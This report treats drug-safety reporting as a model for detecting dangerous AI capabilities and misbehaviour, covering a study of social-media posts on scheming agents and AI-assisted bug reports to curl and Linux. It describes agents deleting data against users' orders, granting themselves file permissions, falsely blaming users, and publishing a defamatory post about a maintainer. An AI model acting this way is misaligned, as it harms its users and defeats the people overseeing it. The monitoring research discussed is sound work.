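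A more convenient form doesn't necessarily bring in many more reports. WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017, built a phone app for reporting side effects. According to the final report by the Innovative Medicines Initiative, which funded the project, people downloaded the app more than 10,000 times in Britain, the Netherlands and Croatia, but it brought in few reports compared with other routes. In Burkina Faso and Zambia, where local drug-safety centres promoted the app, reporting rose markedly after the launch. The app may have helped most where reporting had been difficult before, since Britain, for instance, had already had its Yellow Card reporting scheme for half a century. Most AI users have no habit of reporting capabilities to anyone, so their situation may be closer to that in Burkina Faso and Zambia.

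### Publicity, lawsuits and crowded databases

The number of reports can rise when nothing about a drug has changed. After the blood thinner Pradaxa went on sale, the FDA received so many reports of bleeding that it opened a review. According to the trade magazine MM+M, FDA officials attributed the surge to stimulated reporting, meaning the drug's novelty and media coverage had encouraged people to report. They checked this with Mini-Sentinel, an FDA system that searches insurance claims and health records, and found that patients bled no more often on Pradaxa than on the older drug warfarin.

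Mini-Sentinel made it possible to answer the question because it also covers patients who took the drug and did not bleed, which supplied the denominator that the reports lacked. A developer that hosts its own model could similarly check its logs to see whether a surge in posts about exploits matches a surge in sessions that produce exploits.

Researchers disagree about how often publicity increases reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) studied FAERS reports about 100 drugs before and after FDA safety alerts. For 43 of the drugs, they could also measure how reporting changed around a sham alert date, set five quarters before the real one. Between the two quarters before the alert and the two quarters after it, reports rose by at least 50% for seven of the 43 drugs around the real date and for seven around the sham date. The median change was 1% for real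 alerts and 9% for sham ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study also counted separately the reports of the specific reaction named in each alert. Over four quarters, these reports fell by a median of 4.8% after real alerts and rose by 59.3% after sham ones. This probably doesn't mean that alerts discourage reporting, because the year after a sham alert was the year before the real one, and a growing number of reports may have prompted the FDA to act. If so, the comparison would understate how much alerts stimulate reporting. Most of the authors worked for AdverseEvents, a company that sold analysis of FAERS data and would have benefited if the data looked reliable.

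Even so, Hoffman and colleagues found clear surges in reports for a few drugs, and they list earlier studies from several countries that did too. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* describes a French case in which reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after warnings in 2001. A surge can also spread to similar products. Cutroneo and colleagues mention that when the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn because of rhabdomyolysis, reports of the condition increased for other drugs in its class. An alarming story about one AI model might likewise prompt posts about competing models.

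Stimulated reports may still be true. After a warning, for example, doctors may recognise a reaction they used to overlook. Publicity about an AI exploit can also increase how often people use the capability, because readers may copy the prompts and find exploits of their own. Media coverage of Pradaxa could not cause bleeding in this way. An investigator who sees a surge should therefore check when the sessions took place as well as when people posted about them. Sessions that predate the coverage suggest that it prompted people to report earlier use, while later sessions suggest that it prompted the use itself.

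Some people have financial reasons to report. Lawyers who sue drug companies submit reports on behalf of their clients, and two FDA officials have written that these reports can affect the detection of safety signals, according to *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019). The reports may be accurate, but drugs that are the subject of lawsuits get many more of them than other drugs do.

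Many reports about one product can also hide a signal about another, which drug-safety researchers call masking. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured this effect for a condition in which bone tissue dies. Drugs against bone loss and an HIV drug that was the subject of lawsuits accounted for 58% of the cases in FAERS. The study calculated the reporting odds ratio for 34 control drugs that should have had no link with the condition. This ratio is similar to the PRR, equals (a/b) / (c/d), and should be about 1 for such drugs. The median was 0.16. Excluding reports about the bone-loss and HIV drugs raised it to 0.38, and excluding reports about steroids as well raised it to 0.44.

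The median score for the controls was 0.16, so a drug that attracted three times as many reports of the condition as a typical control would still score only about 0.48 and appear to protect bones. The same could happen to model A. If another model became famous for hacking and attracted 3,000 reports of exploits, exploits would make up about 13% of the reports for all models other than A, and model A's PRR would drop from 5 to 0.11.

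*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* states that masking is seldom important in large databases and mainly affects events that people rarely report. It could still matter for AI reports, because people rarely report dangerous capabilities and a new database would start small. Analysts can check for masking by repeating the calculation without the product that dominates the reports.

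### Social media posts about medicines

Most people who have a side effect never fill in a form, but some of them mention it online. The WEB-RADR project tested whether software could turn such posts into useful signals. In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) collected Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015. They searched the posts for two lists of known problems: 200 safety signals that the project had validated, and 62 FDA changes to drug labels. There were 4.3 million posts about the drugs on the first list and 2.0 million about those on the second.

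Software extracted the names of drugs and reactions from each post. The researchers then applied the PRR, the IC and simple counts to the posts and to VigiBase reports from the same years. They scored each method by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen drug-event pair that is a real problem above a randomly chosen pair that is not, so guessing scores 0.5.

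| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, 200 validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Area under the curve, 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Validated signals detected early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes detected early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

Social media did no better than guessing. VigiBase, a dedicated reporting system, did better but still failed to detect about two thirds of the validated signals before they were first recognised. The test may have favoured VigiBase somewhat, because spontaneous reports had probably first revealed some of the problems on the lists.

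Caster and colleagues concluded that companies and regulators should not run broad statistical searches of Twitter and Facebook at the expense of other safety work. IMI's final report was slightly more positive, identifying a few "hot spots" where posts might add information: "skin discomfort", "drug tolerance" and "elevated mood". Patients may not think these are worth a visit to the doctor, and may not regard elevated mood as a complaint at all. This is mildly encouraging for detecting AI capabilities, because people who discover that a model can do something remarkable are often pleased about it.

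Other research is more favourable. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box*, a 2021 review of 14 studies, reports that most found signals on social media, mainly on specialised health forums, between three months and nine years before regulators acted. But the review covered drugs that regulators later acted on. Finding an early post about a drug with a known problem is much easier than picking that post out from thousands of false alarms before the problem is known, which is what Caster and colleagues tried to do with software.

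The software was also crude. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2024 review of 60 studies, criticises WEB-RADR for recognising side effects mainly by matching strings of text, a method it calls very basic even for its time. The project's own results suggest this mattered, since the software recognised about twice as many of the side effects in posts after researchers added phrases people had used in earlier VigiBase reports to its dictionary.

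Current language models can distinguish "this headache is killing me" from a report of a death, which string matching cannot do, so the 2018 failure is weak evidence against searching posts with current tools. But better language models will not help if hardly anyone posts about a problem, or if posts leave out the dose, the other medicines and the timing. The choice of platform may matter as much as the method of analysis. Twitter and Facebook were general platforms, whereas programmers and security researchers discuss AI agents in detail in places that resemble the specialised health forums.

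Regulators also distinguish between posts that a company searches for and reports that people send in. EMA's guideline classes social media monitoring as organised data collection. The company must document in advance what it wants to learn, which sources and dates it will cover, how it will review the posts and how it will handle any side effects it finds. An AI developer that searches forums could adopt the same rule with little effort, and outsiders could then judge whether a result of "no worrying posts" came from a thorough search.

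### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A patient who reports a side effect has usually suffered from it and wants it to stop. A bug hunter who finds that a model can write exploits may benefit from the discovery and keep it secret, because a report could lead the developer to tighten its safeguards. The share of cases that go unreported may therefore be higher than medicine's 94% for valuable or criminal uses of AI, and lower for impressive feats that users want to show off.

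AI models also change more after release than drugs do. A warfarin tablet contains the same drug as it did ten years ago, so reports from different years and countries are about the same drug. But a developer can update a model or its hidden instructions without changing its name, and other companies keep changing the agent software around it. Drug-safety departments now have this problem with their own AI tools. Bryant (2026), in *Leap of fAIth*, writes that a model that appears unchanged may have a new prompt or version behind it, so validating it once at launch is not enough.

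Dividing reports among model versions and agent software also undermines the statistics. If model A's 30 reports of working exploits are spread over five versions and four kinds of agent software, each combination has 1.5 reports on average, which is below the minimum of three. If analysts pool all the reports, they may miss a jump in ability in the latest version. A drug company can wait several years for reports to accumulate, but by then most AI models have successors.

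Investigators can often repeat an event reported by an AI user, which is a large advantage over drug-safety reporting. Doctors can seldom give a patient the drug again to see whether a dangerous reaction returns, so regulators depend on many similar reports and on judgements about cause. A developer with the session record can run the same model on the same version of the file server a hundred times and count how often it produces a working exploit. This gives a success rate with a known denominator, which forum posts cannot supply. Repeating the event requires the developer to keep old versions of the model, and the reporter to describe the agent software well enough for someone else to set it up.

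Medical experience also suggests which capabilities user reports are likely to detect. Cutroneo and colleagues consider spontaneous reports well suited to detecting rare reactions that are usually caused by a drug, such as torsades de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart rhythm. For common problems with many causes, such as cancer and heart disease, they recommend health records, because no single doctor can tell whether the drug was responsible. A complete novice obtaining a working zero-day exploit within an hour is like the rare reaction, since there are few explanations other than the model. A gradual improvement in phishing emails is more like heart disease, because people wrote such emails long before AI and no individual recipient could tell that a model had made them more convincing.

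## Mining social media posts for AI misbehaviour

WEB-RADR's software recognised side effects in posts mainly by matching text strings, and it did no better than guessing. Researchers can now have a language model read each post, including any attached screenshot. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this with posts on X (formerly Twitter) about AI systems that acted against their users' wishes. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project.

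They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals the user or developer did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. An agent that openly deletes files after its user forbids it would qualify, as would one that lies about having finished a job. Such incidents offer some preliminary evidence of models' propensity to misbehave, but the study could not measure it for any model because the researchers did not know how many sessions passed without trouble. A search for dangerous capabilities would have a different target but could use much of the same method.

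### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers first searched X by keyword. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. They used more than 1,000 keywords, most of them variations on 175 base terms such as "sabotage", "sneaky" and "without asking". Signs of alarm included "yikes", "wtf" and a skull emoji.

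A fast, cheap language model then screened the posts. Its instructions favoured high recall, meaning it should let through many irrelevant posts rather than lose a relevant one. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts, extracted the text from their screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9.

A post that made a claim without evidence could score at most 2. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour was a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, though the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. A score of 7 required evidence that would concern a sceptical expert. The model was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt.

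| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts found by keyword | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents after deduplication | 698 | 78% |

Deduplication took three steps. Software first turned a summary of each post into a list of weighted word counts and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 0 for two texts with no words in common and 1 for two with the same words in the same proportions. It grouped posts with an average similarity of at least 0.45, which produced 809 clusters. It then reduced these to 690 by merging clusters that involved the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts were less than about two months apart and their average similarity was at least 0.15.

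Finally, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts, which changed the total to 698. They call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as software used for this step, so they seem to have used the model to help.

Deduplication made a large difference. For example, 112 of the 895 posts were about a single event, in which an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents, deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop.

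The reviewers also wrongly counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five separate incidents, although two described the deletion of the same production database, two described the same wiped codebase and one was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion probably happened before the study period, since the paper cites a *Fortune* article about it from July 2025. The study's dates therefore show when people posted, which can be months after the event.

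### What the incidents looked like

Of the 698 incidents, 516 only just qualified with a score of 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In one typical case, Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed the user had written the message. In another, a Gemini agent edited a configuration file to give itself permission to write to files it was only supposed to read.

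Some incidents caused real damage. Claude Code deleted a company's entire production infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' work. Google's Antigravity coding agent erased a user's whole D: drive when asked to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the worst harms are hard to attribute to scheming, because the agents may have misunderstood their instructions.

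The incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how an account that evidently belonged to an AI agent proposed a small performance improvement to the library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it from the discussion of its rejected code.

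The agent's anonymous operator came forward a few days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied commissioning the attack or reading it before publication. In Shambaugh's account of the explanation, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack.

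User reports can help in a case like this because no developer's logs would have recorded everything that happened. The report came from the agent's target. The operator was in the best position to notice the misbehaviour, but says the agent worked unsupervised. However, such a report may not reveal which model was responsible. According to the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry, neither the operator nor the underlying model was identified.

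Shaffer Shane and colleagues concluded that the agent was not following malicious instructions, partly because the operator later published its system prompt (the standing instructions it worked under) and nothing in it called for such behaviour. This assumes the operator published the real prompt. News coverage also introduced errors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained that an Ars Technica article contained quotations he had never written, and Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them. A language model that scores posts about such an article could easily treat the invented quotations as evidence.

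### How well the model scored the posts

To check the scoring, two human experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 81

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of posts that one rater scored i and the other scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two raters' scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two human raters reached 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the humans' consensus, the highest of the nine models, and gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the task.

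This suggests that the model applied the scale about as well as the experts did. It doesn't show that the model was better, since averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual errors and makes the consensus easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts they used to report its performance, so part of its lead may be luck.

Kappa is also a poor guide to the count of incidents. A disagreement between 4 and 5 carries only a sixteenth of the penalty for a disagreement between 4 and 8, but it still determines whether a post counts as an incident. Since 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, a slightly stricter model might have found far fewer incidents.

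The set of 52 posts is also much too small to show how many of the 698 incidents are genuine. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.05% of irrelevant posts, screening roughly 183,000 posts would produce about 90 false reports, or a tenth of the 895. An error rate of 0.4% would produce about 730, and most of the incidents would be wrong. At either rate, 52 posts would probably contain no such error. The researchers also chose the posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the set doesn't reflect the mix of posts that the model screened.

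Having experts check 200 incidents drawn at random from the 698 would be a better test. If they confirmed 150, the confirmation rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 81%. Checking another random sample from the 3.2 million posts that the cheap model discarded would help estimate how many genuine cases the screening missed.

Automated detectors can make convincing mistakes. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a laboratory test that seemed to show OpenAI's o1 model scheming because the detector had treated an empty file as a covert violation.

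### Four ways a post can mislead

Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four threats to the authenticity of their incidents and rely mainly on the scoring model to deal with all four.

Users can fake transcripts, so the model gives low scores to jokes, scams and promotional posts, where fakes are more likely. Users can also exaggerate or leave out context, so the model lowers the score if the context is unclear or if the user's prompts might explain the behaviour. Because an ordinary error can look like scheming, the model is instructed to assume an error when in doubt. Finally, a post may describe a laboratory experiment. The model is supposed to label these posts so that the researchers can exclude them.

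These precautions probably remove many poor reports, but they all depend on a model's reading of the post, so a sober post with a plausible forged screenshot would pass. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents and suggest contacting the people who posted if a use of the data requires more certainty. The model also didn't always follow its instructions. It was supposed to give 0 to any post without a transcript, but the published examples include one with only an email exchange.

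The researchers consider links to shared chats more reliable than screenshots because users can't doctor the linked chats. However, people running an agent in a terminal window can often share only a screenshot, and many of the most interesting cases involve agents.

Another weakness is that several incidents rely on a confession. For example, when a user confronted one agent about a technical recommendation, it admitted to a "control bias" in favour of keeping itself at the centre of the system. A model can invent an explanation for its behaviour just as it can invent a fact, especially if the user's question suggests the answer. A deleted file is much better evidence, because the user can check that it is gone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly note that the reasoning a model writes before it answers may not reflect how it reached the answer.

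Critics have questioned whether this behaviour should be called "scheming". A Sify article responding to the study argued that no AI is scheming, cheating or lying, and that people should watch the companies that build it. The AI Security Institute, which later funded CLTR's project, made a more detailed criticism in 2025. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute complained that laboratory studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and often exaggerated their results. It compared them with 1970s research that credited chimpanzees with sign language.

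Posts about real use avoid the objection that the tests were artificial, but 698 anecdotes still have no control group. The dispute over terminology matters less for a warning system. If an agent deletes a database after its user forbids it, the developer needs to know about it regardless of whether the cause was a hidden goal or a misread instruction.

### Why the count rose fivefold

The rise in incidents between the first and last 32 days of the study drew more attention than any other result. To check whether people were simply complaining more about AI, the researchers compared the rise with two broader counts.

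| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Random variation can't plausibly explain the rise in incidents. A regression on the daily counts estimated the rise at about 47% a month. After the researchers adjusted for the two broader counts, the estimate fell to the equivalent of about 27% a month. More discussion of AI's faults therefore seems to explain only part of the increase.

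Other explanations remain, because neither comparison measures how much people used agents. The number of incidents in a month is roughly

I = A × m × p

where A is the number of agent sessions, m the chance that an agent misbehaves in a session, and p the chance that the misbehaviour leads to a post scoring 5 or more. If people ran three times as many sessions and p rose by 63%, incidents would rise 4.9 times without any change in m.

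Use could easily have tripled during the study, since OpenClaw and several new models for agents came out in that time. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded could work in unconstrained environments. New products also change what can go wrong in a session. A chatbot without access to someone's email can only give bad advice about it, but an agent with access can delete the inbox.

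Publicity may have made users more likely to post about incidents, an effect drug regulators would call stimulated reporting. Deduplication merges the 112 posts about one deleted inbox, but it doesn't correct for the other reports those posts prompted. A programmer who reads them may decide to post about an agent that deleted some files the week before, and the software will correctly count this as a separate incident.

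Users may also have started to post better evidence. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more rose from 0.21% to 0.61%. Misbehaviour may have become more common, but coding agents also display the commands they run, so a screenshot of an agent session is often stronger evidence than a screenshot of a chat. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain the trend.

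A developer could test these explanations by following one unchanged model in one unchanged product. If public incidents per million sessions doubled while misbehaviour in a random sample of sessions stayed the same, the increase would come from reporting. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, an earlier LessWrong post, proposed that developers look for scheming in internal and external use of their models while protecting customers' privacy. This monitoring could also supply the missing denominator, the total number of sessions.

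### The Observatory's later figures

CLTR has continued the project as the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). An unsigned summary, Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives figures of 306 for July and 1,664 in total by August. It reports an increase of 93.67%, which implies about 158 incidents in June.

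The steep rise in the original study did not continue. July had 9.9 incidents a day, compared with 10.0 in the study's last 32 days, and June had only about half as many. People are unlikely to have halved their use of agents between March and June. The Observatory may have changed its methods, newer models may have behaved better, or the excitement over the deleted inbox and the matplotlib agent may have faded. The count can change a lot in a few months for reasons that nobody has identified.

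July's increase also coincided with a wave of publicity about misbehaving AI agents. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that month, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes several such incidents that surfaced within a few weeks. Users who had just read about them may have been quicker to post about their own agents' mistakes. The Observatory could check this by comparing its daily counts before and after each disclosure, counting each mistake on the day it happened where the post gives that date.

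Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) adds that software developers posted most of this year's cases, usually about AI they were using at work. Most incidents caused no significant harm, but the Observatory classified a growing proportion as more severe because of the deception or misalignment involved. This proportion might be more informative than the total number of cases, since extra publicity would probably bring in many minor complaints too. But it depends on the same kind of automated scoring, and publicity about deception could encourage people to report it.

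Counts like this can also overlap. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that collects AI incidents from news stories. The monitor's software classified coverage of the July figure as a separate incident, so combining the two sources would count the same events twice.

Public posts still reveal cases that other public sources lack. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), while the Observatory recorded about 460 in June and July alone. Developers' private records are far larger. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Many of these may come from tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many incidents X users fail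 to report, but it suggests that a developer who relied on public posts would see only a small part of the problem.

### A search for cyber capabilities

We can learn almost nothing from the study's results about whether models can write dangerous exploits. Its keywords include "exploit", "zero day" and "privilege escalation", so it would probably have collected the programmer's post about the file server if the post came with a screenshot. But the screening model rated posts that might describe misuse as only medium, and only posts rated high seem to have passed. If this one had passed, the scoring model would have given it 0, because an agent that writes an exploit on request is doing what its user wants. The 698 incidents would therefore include few such posts even if there were many on X.

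A cyber version would need different rules at nearly every stage.

| Stage | Search for scheming | Search for cyber capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Words for misbehaviour and alarm | Words for results, such as "root shell", "bounty" and "proof of concept", and for delight |
| Evidence required | A screenshot or shared chat | Also code, a technical write-up or an entry in a public list of software flaws |
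| Deliberate misuse | Score 0 | Keep, since the user's motive doesn't affect what the model can do |
| Main question | Did the AI act against its user's wishes? | Did the exploit work, and how much did the user help? |
| Laboratory experiments | Exclude | Keep and label |
| Deduplication | By product and action | By software flaw, then by model and agent software |

Experiments are more useful for assessing models' capabilities than their propensities. Matias and Zhang mention that in June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto used publicly available models to power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The worm is good evidence of what those models can do, but little evidence of what they tend to do in ordinary use, because the researchers set out to build it.

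Posts found by a cyber search would be easier to check. Investigators often can't establish why an agent deleted a file, but they can run an exploit against a copy of the server. They could therefore accept many more false alarms than a study of trends could. Suppose 20 of 3.4 million posts describe a dangerous capability that the developer doesn't know about, and the software flags 16 of them along with one in every 10,000 of the other posts. The developer would receive about 356 posts over five months, of which fewer than 5% would be real. Those posts would be a very poor measure of a trend, but a small security team could check the two or three that arrived each day.

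The search would miss anyone who doesn't post on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect to find more material on Reddit and on GitHub, where many programmers share code, and security researchers often publish on their own blogs. Nearly all the published search terms are in English. People who responsibly report a flaw to a software maker tend to keep quiet until it is fixed, so a post about the file server might appear weeks after the agent wrote the exploit. The search would also miss bug hunters who don't mention AI in their posts.

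Researchers could find out how much this matters using the 3.4 million posts already collected. They could take a list of cyber capabilities that developers or testers have since confirmed, run the new search over those posts, and count how many of the capabilities a user had described before the developer announced them. The list should include capabilities found in private testing, because a list drawn only from famous posts would make the search look better than it is.

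## Security bug reports as a measure of cyber capability

Bug hunters who never mention AI on X still have to convince maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, that the flaws they find are real. Maintainers check each claim against the code. Reports to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, can therefore have a known confirmation rate, which is the share of investigated reports that prove to be real. The incident counts from X had no confirmation rate.

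Security bug reports are a kind of natural experiment. Many people have used whatever AI they had to search the same programs for flaws, and experienced maintainers have judged the results. If AI gets better at finding flaws, more of the reports should be correct. But nobody controlled who searched, what they hoped to gain or how strict the maintainers were.

### curl: from invented flaws to real ones

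The file transfer tool curl has about 176,000 lines of code and perhaps 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying bounties for security flaws, ranging from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the bounty produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. The share of submissions that were real fell from more than 15% in the early years to below 5% in 2025.

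Many of the false reports came from AI. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 that claimed a new exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol. It included a proof of concept and debugger output, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters didn't work well either, because they could open new accounts.

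The curl project was also receiving reports of real flaws found with AI at the same time. On 11 August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team reported a flaw that curl confirmed, the first accurate report Stenberg had seen that appeared to rely on AI. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with the AI code analyser ZeroPath, and the project made about 50 fixes from it. The security firm Aisle reported another real vulnerability that month, found with its own AI system. These findings were not visible in the 2025 average because careless reports outnumbered them.

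Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to the code-sharing site GitHub. Reports fell substantially during February. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, because GitHub lacked features the team needed. In an April post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. By October, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

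| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week by September | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Batch of 5 November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | 0 |

The weekly figure for 2025 comes from Stenberg's (2025) *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. A CVE is an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws. By May 2026, the curl project had published 188 in total, and late that month the team projected 55 for the full year. Stenberg's (2026) *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*, one of his newsletters about his work, reports that the project had already published 45 that year and had at least 20 more waiting. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026.

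The pace has been uneven since then. About 10 reports a day arrived for several days in October, according to Stenberg's (2026) *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Only eight arrived in the week in the last row of the table, which Stenberg (2026) describes in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. None of the eight was a vulnerability, but this is weak evidence that AI had become less accurate, because at a confirmation rate of 15%, a set of eight reports would contain no vulnerabilities about 27% of the time. On 5 December the project had 19 CVEs ready to publish and another 25 findings it had not yet examined, according to Stenberg's (2026) *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

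### The Linux kernel

The security team for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, went through a similar change. LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025) quotes the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying that the team received about one AI-invented report a week. In March 2026 another maintainer, Willy Tarreau, gave figures for all reports, which Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* repeats. The number had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to about 10 a week, and then to five to ten a day. The latest figure is at least 11 times the first, and most of the new reports were correct.

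In a March 2026 interview with The Register, *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*, Kroah-Hartman said that real reports had suddenly replaced worthless ones about a month earlier, and that security teams across major open-source projects saw the same change. Asked for the cause, he said, "We don't know. Nobody seems to know why." He guessed that many tools had improved or that more people had started looking.

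By May the main problem was duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, complained that the security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes him as saying that maintainers spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had fixed the problem a week or a month earlier.

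The number of CVEs per kernel release has also risen, from about 500 towards 2,000. This is weaker evidence than the security list because the kernel project, which has issued its own CVEs since 2024, gives one to almost any fix that might affect security, even if nobody reported the bug as a vulnerability. The count therefore depends on how many bugs developers fix and how cautiously the project labels them, as well as on what AI can find.

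### Which numbers carry the signal

The number of reports was misleading in 2025. Based on Stenberg's figures, for every 100 reports curl received in 2024, it received 200 to 250 in 2025 and would receive 400 to 500 at the 2026 rate. At the confirmation rates above, the number of real vulnerabilities went from about 15 to fewer than 13, and then to between 60 and 80. Report counts alone would show a large rise in 2025, when the number of real vulnerabilities fell, and only a doubling in 2026, when it rose at least sixfold.

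Tracking the confirmation rate would have corrected this mistake, though not immediately. Suppose an analyst watches 30 reports a month, of which 5% are normally real, and raises an alarm in any month when at least five are real. False alarms would occur in about 1.6% of months. If the true rate rose to 15%, the alarm would go off in about 48% of months, so the analyst would typically need a month or two to notice the change. Ten projects of curl's size would together supply 30 reports in three days instead of a month.

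A model can have a dangerous capability even when few security bug reports are confirmed. The confirmation rate reflects the work of the typical person who sends a report, but a developer also needs to know what the most skilled users can achieve. Big Sleep and Aisle found real flaws in the same year that fewer than one report in twenty was real. An analyst should therefore track the number of confirmed AI-assisted findings as well as the rate, and read the best findings individually.

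Severity is a better measure of danger, provided the maintainers assess it rather than the reporters, who have reasons to exaggerate. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls it basically unheard of for a reporter to understate a problem. Most of the curl flaws from 2026 are minor, and many depend on unlikely combinations of options. On 15 September, however, Anthropic researcher Luna Tong reported one that the curl team rated high. The team had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021, the more recent in October 2023. It confirmed Tong's report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

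A serious flaw can be easy to find, however, so severity is not a reliable measure of capability. The results also depend on how many flaws earlier searches have left. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. But other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so a single scan was a hard test of the model and weak evidence about how it would perform on less carefully maintained software.

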